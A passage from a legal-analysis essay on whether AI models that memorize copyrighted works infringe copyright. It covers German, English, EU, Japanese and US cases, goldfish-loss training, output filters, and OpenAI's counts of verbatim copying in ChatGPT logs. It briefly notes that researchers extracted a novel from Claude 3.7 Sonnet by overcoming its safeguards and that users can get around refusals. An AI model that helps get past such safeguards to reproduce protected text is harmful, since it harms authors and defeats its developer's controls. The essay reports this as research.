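The court's order bans OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them publicly available in ChatGPT's answers. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. With a perfect output filter, OpenAI would comply with the second ban but still breach the first. To comply with both, it would have to obtain a license, remove the lyrics from the model or stop storing the model in Germany. Removing the lyrics would be difficult, since tests of unlearning have often recovered the supposedly forgotten material.

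OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and it owes GEMA damages, though the court has not set an amount. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. It can enforce either ban during the appeal if it provides €200,000 in security. The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*.

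Most scholars seem to agree with the court's central holding that memorization is reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes this as the prevailing view in German and international scholarship, though a minority, including Leistner and Antoine, disagrees.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite result about Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had accused Stability of training on millions of its pictures, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. The judge, Joanna Smith, later made clear that she had not ruled on that claim, Mondaq reports.

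Getty kept a claim for secondary infringement, which in UK law covers importing, possessing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable model could qualify (Wilkins, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, 2025). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

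The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Smith found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of the pictures, whereas GEMA could show the Munich judges its lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* reads the English decision broadly, as holding that a model's parameters are not a copy of a protected work. But the sentence of Smith's conclusion quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* concerned a model "which does not store or reproduce any copyright works". An English court could therefore still find a copy in a model that had clearly memorized a novel.

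Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on December 16, 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an article can be an infringing copy even if nobody has made an actual copy. Getty relies on a rule that an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and contends that Stability could not have made the model in the UK without copying its pictures. If the appeal succeeds, suppression of any kind may not be a defense to this type of claim in England, because even a model that had memorized nothing could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

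### GEMA v. Suno

On July 31, 2026, the Munich chamber that had ruled against OpenAI applied the same reasoning to music. Suno, an American company, sells a program that generates songs from text prompts. GEMA sued it over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained on recordings of all six, which it took from YouTube by bypassing a measure meant to prevent downloads.

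GEMA prompted Suno's program with a song's title, its lyrics and a musical style, but nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt 4 to 176 times until it got a song close to the original. According to Conventus Law, Suno answered that GEMA had provoked the results and that the model was too small to hold even 1% of the training data.

The judges rejected the argument about size because GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six songs. They also held that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, since the probabilities stay the same each time. This is correct, but more attempts also make a coincidental match more likely. The court compared the melodies note by note and refused to appoint an expert. A stronger test would have repeated the procedure with songs written after the model was trained, as Ahmed and colleagues did with a new novel. Six matching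 melodies are unlikely to be coincidences, but the extra test would have shown how often lyrics and a style are enough for the model to produce something close to a tune it was not trained on.

The court did not require an exact copy. It treated what the model had retained from a work as more important than how much it had retained, and compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards details that listeners can't hear. A developer therefore can't rely on small changes in the output to show that the weights contain no copy.

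The judges went further on the text-and-data-mining exception than they had in the OpenAI case. They accepted that it can apply to training a generative model, but said that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, training on protected works falls entirely outside the exception. The OpenAI judgment recorded that researchers had no complete way to stop models from outputting memorized text. If other courts accept both statements, developers in Germany could lose the exception even for ordinary training copies.

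Suppressing memorization during training therefore matters much more in Germany than it did in *Bartz*, where an output filter was enough. A developer could cite Apertus as evidence that training need not cause memorization, but a copyright owner could also cite it to argue that a company using the ordinary loss chose to risk memorization. The problem is not fully solved, since Apertus still reproduced a few famous texts almost verbatim.

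According to Conventus Law, the finding that Suno directly infringed by offering its model depends on the model having memorized the works and on the works appearing in response to open-ended prompts. That reasoning would not apply to a developer that kept the works out of the weights.

The exception also covers only works that the developer accessed lawfully, and the court held that Suno's access was unlawful because it had bypassed YouTube's protection. No training method could have remedied that failure. The judges also applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use, partly because the songs had reappeared in the output. They left open whether the weights are a copy under US law. Suno can appeal the ruling.

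### Opt-outs and the European exception

The exception that OpenAI and Suno relied on comes from Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It permits copying for "any automated analytical technique" that generates information from text and data. Copyright owners can opt out, and for works online they must do so in a machine-readable form. A separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar institutions has no opt-out.

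An opt-out applies whatever the model later produces. If a novelist has validly opted out, a company that copies the novel in the EU for commercial training needs permission, even if it uses the goldfish loss and the model never repeats a sentence. The United States has no equivalent, since an author can't opt out of fair use. What makes an opt-out valid is less clear. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, a dispute over a dataset for training image generators, Hamburg courts accepted that building such a dataset can fall within the exceptions. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

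The EU Court of Justice may clarify some of this in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, reported in 2023 that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. Gemini added details that weren't in it, such as the dimensions of a special pool. Like Company claims that Google infringed the separate right that EU law gives press publishers, both by training Gemini on its articles and by using them in answers.

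Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thinks the exception generally permits training on protected works, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's suggestion that the risk of memorization could rule the exception out. But he also advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, since there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the legal status of the trained model as part of this hypothetical discussion, in which he sometimes gives only a provisional view. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court had pointed to *Like Company* as the case that would clarify how the EU rules apply to language models, but if the judges follow Szpunar's advice, they probably won't decide whether weights can be a copy.

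Advocate General Szpunar wants the court to concentrate on the articles that Gemini retrieves from the web when it answers a question. In his view, Google may infringe if Gemini gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses an article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that a chatbot's provider is responsible for such copying if the copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place. His advice does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he gave it.

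Szpunar also believes publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots from their sites. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and for retrieving articles, so a publisher that blocks them may lose readers who would have found it through search. This is a good objection to treating a right to refuse as real bargaining power, although it concerns retrieval, not training.

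In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to using proportionate technical safeguards to keep their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use or, for open-source models, to warn against them in the documentation.

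The commitment concerns outputs, not what the weights contain, so a developer could meet it with either a filter or the goldfish loss. Signing the code does not protect a developer from a copyright claim. In the Suno case, the Munich court noted the code's own statement that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

### Japan

Japanese law puts more emphasis on why someone copies a work. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows any use necessary for a purpose other than enjoying, or letting others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Data analysis is one of its examples. The exception covers commercial developers and has no formal opt-out, but it doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

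*General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024), guidance from a committee that advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, explains that a developer can copy works for more than one purpose. A developer that deliberately overtrains a model to output the creative expression of particular works intends people to enjoy those works, so it loses the exception. A court may infer this intention if the finished model produces similar text extremely often, but not if it does so only occasionally. Preventing such output therefore helps a developer show that it copied only for analysis.

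The committee also considered how technical measures against similar output affect liability. A court is more likely to hold a company responsible for such output if the company knows its model may produce it and does nothing to prevent it. Preventive measures reduce this risk and may also help users. Infringement in Japan requires reliance on the earlier work. If the model was trained on that work, a court may normally presume reliance, even if the user had never heard of the work. The committee thinks a user might rebut this presumption by showing that technical measures keep the model from producing the work's creative expression.

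The committee thinks a trained model is usually not a copy of its training works. But if the model is highly likely to generate something similar to one of those works, a court might treat the model as a copy and order its destruction. The committee's guidance does not bind courts.

### The American debate

In early US cases, some plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work simply because its developer trained it on their works. The courts in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey* rejected this argument. Lemley and Cooper point out that these decisions do not settle whether a model contains a copy of a particular work it has memorized.

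Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a text is a copy of it under the US statute. By their definition, a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. On this view, training creates the copy and regurgitation only reveals it, so output filters affect only how often it is revealed. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which can record any program equally well, because a model is much better at reproducing some texts than others, and this depends on how the developer trained it.

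In the later paper with Lemley, who has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, Cooper is more cautious about what courts will do. They agree that the weights encode some works in some form. But a model's output often depends partly on chance, and US courts have never had to decide whether something that may or may not reproduce a work is a copy of it. They expect courts to take a practical approach and treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They think this would be unsatisfactory policy and suggest changing the law.

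Courts will need a threshold for deciding when a model counts as a copy of a book. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so if any chance of reproducing a book were enough, every model would be a copy of every book. The choice of threshold matters a great deal for a book such as *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of it, but only about an eighth can be extracted verbatim. Cooper and Grimmelmann's idea of a copy is closer to the memorized share. The extractable share fits Lemley and Cooper's idea better, though it includes passages that may take up to 100,000 attempts to extract, and few judges would call that straightforward.

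### Goldfish training and output filters under each test

Suppose one developer trains a model with the goldfish loss. Another trains a model in the ordinary way, and that model memorizes a novel, but the developer puts a filter in front of it. The table shows the likely result under each approach.

| Approach | Goldfish-trained model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | No copy, unless someone can reconstruct the text | Copy |
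| Lemley and Cooper | Probably no copy | Depends on whether the court tests the model with its filter |
| Munich Regional Court | No copy, unless recognizable parts remain in the weights | Copy, if the owner can prove it |

Lemley and Cooper's test gives an odd result for the filtered model if the court tests the model together with its filter. The same weights would be a copy on a researcher's computer, where nothing blocks the output, but not on the company's servers. If the developer released the weights, they would become a copy without having changed. Testing the weights alone avoids this result, but then the filter would not help the developer show that the model isn't a copy.

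*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, argues for a rule under which a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This would protect a developer whose filter keeps customers from ever seeing the text. But normal use of an open-weight model includes running it without a filter. Customers of commercial services also often fine-tune models, and Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring back long passages of memorized text.

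Even without fine-tuning, whether extraction is straightforward can depend on the model. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first *Harry Potter* novel from little more than the book's opening words, which seems straightforward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only after researchers overcame its safeguards, so a court could reasonably decide either way about Claude.

In the Munich case, an output filter would have helped OpenAI mainly by hiding the evidence. GEMA proved memorization by comparing its lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, which it could not have done if a filter had blocked those answers. The lyrics would still have been in the model's weights, and an expert with access to the model's probabilities could have looked for them there.

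The argument that a model contains no copy is stronger for a goldfish-trained model, but its developer can't assume that it holds. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition allows any method of reconstruction, including the beam searches that recovered text from some of the models trained by Hans and colleagues, so a model might still contain a copy of a text that ordinary prompts don't extract. The experiment by Xu and colleagues with unrelated text in front of each passage suggests that other ways of suppressing verbatim reproduction during training may leave even more of the text in the model.

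Song lyrics are especially difficult to protect with the goldfish loss because they are short and widely quoted. With the settings used for Apertus, a 40-token chorus has about a 45% chance of containing no skipped token. The chorus is also shorter than the hash window, so the choice of skipped tokens depends partly on the text before it. When websites quote the chorus after different introductions, different tokens are skipped, and the model can eventually train on every word. Skipping one token in four and using a shorter hash window would protect the chorus better, but the tokens skipped in its first few words would still vary with the introduction.

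## Outputs that keep the content but not the wording

US copyright law protects some parts of a book, such as a detailed plot, even when all the wording is changed, and it leaves some exact wording unprotected. A model that can't repeat one sentence of a novel may therefore still infringe the novelist's copyright. Developers who suppress verbatim output tend to assume instead that whatever a model still retains from a book is an idea or a fact, free for anyone to use.

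### Methods, facts and plots

Charles Selden published a book that explained his bookkeeping system and included blank ledger forms. A rival named Baker sold forms that served much the same purpose but arranged the columns differently. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court ruled for Baker because Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system but not the system itself, which only a patent could have protected. A company whose chatbot learns a statistical method from a textbook and explains it in different words is in Baker's position.

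In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that Feist did not infringe copyright when it copied more than a thousand listings from Rural's telephone directory. Rural had worked to collect the names and numbers, but they were facts it hadn't created, and putting them in alphabetical order took no creativity. Authors do own their original wording of facts, so other people may repeat the facts but have to phrase them differently.

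Plots are harder because anyone can describe the same plot in more or less detail. In Anne Nichols's play *Abie's Irish Rose*, a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, and their fathers quarrel until grandchildren bring them together. Universal made a film with a similar premise, and Nichols sued. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit wrote in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that copyright can't stop at the literal text, or a plagiarist could escape by "immaterial variations". But a description of a play that leaves out enough of what happens will fit many other plays too. Protection ends at some level of detail, and Hand thought nobody would ever be able to say exactly where. He ruled for Universal because the film shared little more with the play than the quarrel, the marriage, the grandchildren and some stock characters.

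By contrast, the merger doctrine can leave even exact wording unprotected. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, owning those expressions would mean owning the idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), Procter & Gamble had copied a sweepstakes entry rule almost word for word, but the First Circuit refused to protect the rule because there are few ways to tell people where to write their names and addresses. A model that recites a standard dosage instruction might likewise fail a memorization test without infringing copyright.

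When the original mixes protected and unprotected elements, courts in New York apply a "more discerning" version of the ordinary-observer test that compares only the protected ones, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) explained in a ruling on several of the suits against OpenAI. Lemley and Cooper note that the Ninth Circuit combines an objective comparison with a test of how the audience responds.

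### One passage in five versions

Suppose a novel contains the following passage. The flood is real, but the village and the people are fictional.

> On the last night of January 1953, when the sea came over the wall at Marrow End, Edith Pell carried the clock upstairs before she carried her father. He weighed less than the clock, and he complained. By midnight the kitchen chairs were knocking against the ceiling. Her father asked what time it was. She had stopped the clock to move it, so she told him it was ten past nine, and they both behaved as though that were true until the boat came.

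A model that has memorized the novel could output this exactly. It could also change a few words:

> On the last night of January 1953, when the sea came over the wall at Marrow End, Edith Pell took the clock upstairs before she took her father. He weighed less than it did and grumbled more. By midnight the kitchen chairs were bumping against the ceiling like guests who had come at the wrong hour. Her father asked what time it was. She had stopped the clock to move it, so she said it was ten past nine, and they both behaved as though that were true until the boat came.

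A close paraphrase replaces most of the wording but follows the passage sentence by sentence:

> When the flood broke over the sea wall at Marrow End on January 31, 1953, Edith Pell took the clock up to safety first and her father second. The clock was heavier, but he grumbled more. Around midnight the chairs from the kitchen were bobbing against the ceiling, as if visitors had turned up at a bad time. Edith had stopped the clock for the move, so when he wanted to know the hour, she said ten past nine, and the two of them kept up the pretense until rescuers rowed in.

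A scene-by-scene summary gives the same passage a few lines:

> A flood reaches a coastal village in 1953. Edith rescues a clock, then her frail, grumbling father, and they wait upstairs while the furniture floats below. When he asks the time, she makes up an answer, and they both pretend to believe it until a boat arrives.

Finally, the model could state a bare fact:

> The North Sea flooded the east coast of England on the night of January 31, 1953.

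The table compares the exact and near-verbatim tests for 50-token passages with the likely view of a US court. A developer could still argue fair use for any of these outputs.

| Version | Exact test | Near-verbatim test | Likely view of a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Caught | Caught | Copies protected expression |
| A few words changed | Missed | Caught | Same as the exact copy |
| Close paraphrase | Missed | Missed | Probably copies protected expression |
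| Scene-by-scene summary | Missed | Missed | Depends on the detail and on how much of the novel it covers |
| Bare fact | Missed | Missed | Lawful |

The version with a few words changed keeps 87 of the 93 original words in order. Its longest unchanged run is 29 words, which is too short for the exact test to catch. Such changes are the immaterial variations that Hand had in mind.

The close paraphrase never shares more than four words in a row with the original, so hardly any filter would stop it. But it keeps the joke about the father's weight and the comparison of the chairs to badly timed guests, both of which the novelist invented. The Second Circuit held in *Salinger v. Random House* (1987) that such close paraphrase can infringe copyright, as quotation can. The biographer in that case had reworded passages from J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters.

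The summary describes the events without the jokes. A few lines about one scene would probably be too little to infringe, but summarizing every scene in the novel this way would reproduce its whole plot.

"Edith Pell saved the clock before her father" is as short and plain as the statement about the flood, but it isn't a fact in the legal sense, because the novelist made it up. Copying one such sentence takes too little to infringe, but copying a large number of them can. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a *Seinfeld* quiz book. The book's 643 questions tested what readers knew about the television show, and the court held that this knowledge consisted of the writers' expression.

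### Plot summaries and news summaries

On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's output infringes novelists' copyrights. His decision (800 F. Supp. 3d 602) relied on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels. One was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. The other was an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, according to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*.

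Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) quotes Stein's view that the summary captured the feel of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he acknowledged the summaries left out some twists, but called them attempts at "abridgment or condensation" of central elements that copyright protects.

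In this early ruling, Stein held only that a reasonable jury could find the two outputs substantially similar to Martin's books, and he took no position on fair use. He didn't go through the authors' other examples, most of which he described as "significantly less detailed", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025). A court could easily decide that a short description of a novel's premise is not substantially similar to the novel, as the court in *Nichols* decided about the film.

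Six months earlier, Stein had permanently dismissed a similar claim about news articles. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, complained that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot abridged its articles, usually as bullet points. Stein, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, held that no reasonable jury could find these summaries substantially similar to the articles. The summaries presented the facts in a different order and in different sentences, and they differed from the articles in style, tone and length.

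The two rulings are consistent because a news report stripped of its wording is mostly facts, which nobody owns, while a novel stripped of its wording still contains the author's invention. Even an original theory about real events is free to use. In *Hoehling v. Universal* (1980), the Second Circuit allowed a film studio to use an author's theory that a crew member had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*.

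Haviv and colleagues accordingly describe protection for factual works as thin, so that only verbatim or near-verbatim copying infringes, while protection for expressive works extends far beyond literal copying. Tests for matching text are therefore a fairly good way to tell whether a model's output infringes a reference book, but a poor way to tell whether it infringes a novel. Preventing near-verbatim output removes most of the infringement risk for reference books, though perhaps only the most obvious part of it for novels.

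News summaries can still infringe if they stay too close to the original. Stein relied on *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), in which the Second Circuit found that most of a company's English abstracts of Japanese business news infringed. Many of them were nearly translations of the articles.

In November 2025 another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, allowed news publishers to pursue a claim over what they call "substitutive summaries" by the Canadian developer Cohere. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), 50 of the publishers' 75 examples were verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed verbatim text with close paraphrase. McMahon pointed to entire paragraphs that Cohere's model had copied, so she didn't have to decide whether a summary in entirely new words would infringe.

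Authors have to identify particular outputs that resemble their books. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), which Lemley and Cooper cite, a California court dismissed a claim that every model output infringes the books the model was trained on.

Even a summary that is substantially similar to a novel may be fair use. OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, that its summaries are short and no different from those on Wikipedia or Goodreads. The company finds it implausible that anyone who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a summary, and it points out that George R.R. Martin's website links to chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books.

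Martin doesn't give up his rights by tolerating fan sites, but his links suggest that he doesn't think summaries lose him many readers. OpenAI's argument is persuasive for a summary of a page or so. A much longer one might not be fair use under *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993), which binds Stein. In that case, the Second Circuit rejected fair use for a guidebook that retold episodes of the television series in detail.

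### Measuring copied events and characters

*CopyBench* (2024) was an early attempt to measure copied events and characters, which tests for matching text miss. The researchers had models write stories and compared them with existing fiction, using study-guide summaries to identify the main events. They counted a story as copying if it shared at least five events or three characters with an existing work, ignoring any character named in the prompt. Literal copying rose from 0.2% in the smaller version of Llama 3 to 10.5% in the larger one, and non-literal copying more than doubled from 2.3%.

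The same study tested whether existing safeguards reduced both kinds of copying. Methods that restrict a model while it writes mainly reduced literal copying. Training a finished model to follow instructions could reduce literal copying while making non-literal copying more common. The first result is expected, because a program that blocks a phrase still lets the model describe the same event in other words. The models in the study are now old, but this reasoning applies equally to newer ones.

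*ParaPO* (2025) describes a method that trains a finished model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorized passage to the passage itself. In a creative writing test, the method lowered one model's overlap with existing text from 16.8% to 12.3% for runs of 11 words, but hardly changed the overlap for runs of five. The researchers suspect that the model learned to depart from a memorized text only after reproducing a long stretch of it. If the method worked perfectly, the model would output something like the close paraphrase of Edith's flood, which passes both tests for copied text but probably infringes.

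Other researchers measure semantic similarity, or how close two texts are in meaning. *SCOPE* (2025) evaluates its safeguard mainly this way. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how close the two lists are. This can detect a paraphrase that shares no phrases with the original. But it can't tell whether the shared content is a plot or a set of facts, so a lawful news summary could score as high as an infringing retelling of a novel.

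Models also score higher on the benchmark used in that study if they remain useful on the texts they aren't supposed to copy, which means answering questions about news articles and summarizing books. The question answering fits the law well because the answers are mostly facts. But after the *Game of Thrones* ruling, a model that summarizes books very well might create a legal problem for its developer.

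It is unclear whether anyone has counted copied plot events in the output of a model trained with the goldfish loss. There is little reason to expect a large reduction, since the goldfish model that Hans and colleagues tested often produced text close in meaning to passages it couldn't reproduce. The method interrupts particular sequences of tokens, but a plot can be retold in other words. To stop a model from retelling a novel, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of the plot, which is part of the content that suppressing only the wording was meant to keep.

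### What training takes from a book

The parties in the OpenAI litigation disagree about whether training uses an author's expression at all. OpenAI says it trained its models to find "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns" in language. As evidence, it says it measured progress during training mainly by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Memorizing the training books wouldn't improve that score, so OpenAI argues that its aim must have been to learn patterns that apply to new text. It accepts that novels contain creative expression but denies that it copied them for that expression.

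The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues instead that training encodes word choice, sentence structure, turns of phrase and characters in the model, and that OpenAI wanted books because good prose teaches a model to write well. It quotes an OpenAI engineer who said that a model's performance depends on the dataset and "nothing else".

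The authors also say that OpenAI could have built a useful model without their books, such as one that writes code or recommends a nearby park. If so, the books must have added something else, most obviously skill at writing. OpenAI answers that including whole books is reasonable because a capable model needs an enormous amount of varied text. This better explains why OpenAI used so much text than why that text had to include these novels.

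Sag supports OpenAI on this point and dismisses "vague assertions" that models "absorb" expressive value. In his view, the question is whether the model's output communicates an author's original expression to a new audience. This is a good answer to a claim about training in general, but it helps a developer less with detailed plot summaries, because a summary that retells a novel's invented events communicates some of the novelist's expression to its readers.

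Both sides' descriptions of what the model learns are too broad. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that OpenAI's "statistical patterns" can include a memorized text. The authors' list includes both characters, which copyright can protect, and sentence structure, which generally nobody owns. A model that has learned from thousands of novels how to pace a scene has gained something valuable from their authors' expression. But a skill that applies equally well to books the model has never seen can't be the protected expression of any one of those novels. OpenAI's evidence about unseen text therefore supports its position on general writing ability, even if the company wanted the novels for their prose.

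A court can learn little about plots and characters from the same evidence. OpenAI explains that a model might learn from thousands of texts about the American Revolution that John Adams was the second US president, and might likewise learn that Frodo Baggins is a hobbit who carries a magic ring. Training does work this way, but the law treats the results differently because Adams's presidency is a historical fact, while J. R. R. Tolkien invented Frodo. Frodo's name and a one-line description would be too little to infringe, but a model can learn the rest of his story in the same way.

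A language model could describe the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* without training on the book, because reviews, study guides and fan sites all retell the story. An author therefore cannot establish that a developer copied a book just by showing that the model can describe its plot.

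## How occasional verbatim output weighs in court

None of the methods described so far eliminates copying. Filters miss altered text, users can get around refusals, and even Apertus reproduced a few famous works. A developer that defends its training in court therefore has to explain the copying that remains. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had almost none to consider, but two pending cases involve more, one brought by news publishers and authors against OpenAI in New York and the other by music publishers against Anthropic in California. Neither judge appeared to have ruled on fair use by early December 2026.

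### OpenAI's count

The New York Times attached to its complaint an exhibit with a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such results. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). If the hundred examples took a million attempts rather than two hundred, they would show only that a persistent tester can get ChatGPT to reproduce some articles, not that it does so readily.

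OpenAI's main evidence is a count of copying in real conversations. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, OpenAI asks Judge Sidney Stein to rule for it without a trial. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. OpenAI repeated its figure in an October 23 brief, which PayAuthors summarizes in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

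The results for books are similar. OpenAI (2026) reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages from the authors' 212 books in the same conversations. Twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122. The company credits its safeguards. It has removed duplicates from its training data since 2019, goes through the whole dataset before repeating any excerpt, and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. A Bloom filter then checks the output against the training passages that OpenAI's tests found most likely to reappear.

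The publishers respond mostly with arguments that don't depend on how often ChatGPT repeats an article. In their own October 23 brief, they argue that OpenAI copied whole articles for the same purpose they serve, delivering news, and that the defendants' experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without them (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). The publishers also haven't yet asked Stein to decide their claims about OpenAI's outputs, because they consider the issue premature until he resolves a pending motion for sanctions (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*).

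### How much the sample can show

The publishers wanted 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of those it had preserved, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI then objected to handing over the full conversations, but Stein upheld the order to produce them. Even for a rate this low, a random sample of 20 million conversations would keep the statistical error modest, and the true rate would probably be between 0.8 and 1.8 per million.

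Bias in which conversations OpenAI preserved could matter more. The publishers say that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the conversation. They also accuse OpenAI of destroying about a third of its conversation data in the month after the Times sued, as *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports. OpenAI attributed two spikes in deletions to technical problems. If a third of all conversations were missing and copying was ten times as common in them, the overall rate would be four times OpenAI's figure, but still only about five in a million.

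The count also depends on what the experts treated as a copy. OpenAI describes its 24 news instances as "verbatim" without giving a minimum length alongside the figure, whereas its count for books includes near-verbatim text. It gives two figures for the longest news passage, 29 and 43 words, presumably from different analyses. A 29-word passage would be too short for the usual 50-token extraction test, so the experts did not require long matches. But a search for exact text would miss a copy with a word changed in every line. According to a letter from OpenAI (2025), the publishers' expert expected in July 2025 that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample would fall into a broader category, outputs with information relevant to the publishers' claims. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

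The publishers' rates don't all come from the same sample either. The lowest rate, from the news site The Intercept, would amount to less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so its expert must have searched a larger one.

It is harder to tell how much of the low rate comes from the filter. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the original 20 million, these are probably the 108 million conversations in which the experts found 68 alleged copies of news articles, as reported by PPC Land. Even if all 68 came from the older conversations, the rate there would be 0.8 per million, lower than OpenAI's figure for the original sample.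 The experts may have used different standards, but there is no sign in the logs that copying was common before the filter. OpenAI's other safeguards could explain this, or users may have had little interest in old articles, since two thirds of the Times articles in the case appeared before 1981.

A rate per conversation is also a poor measure of what happens when people want an article, because most of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT supplies protected text when someone asks for it. The conversations also exclude products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, because they come only from ChatGPT. All the models at issue, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, are now old.

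### What a tiny rate amounts to

The number of copies depends on the number of conversations, so the table scales each count to a billion conversations. This assumes that the experts found every copy and that the users, models and safeguards stay the same.

| Count | Found in the sample | Expected per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, OpenAI's expert | 24 in 20 million | 1,200 |
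| News articles, all alleged copies | 68 in 108 million | 630 |
| Books, OpenAI's expert | 14 in 20 million | 700 |
| Books, the authors' review | 31 in 108 million | 290 |

OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week, OpenAI's own figure for how often its models copy news articles would imply about 62,000 copied passages a year. That is a large number of copies, but most would be a sentence or two long, and some would be too short to infringe.

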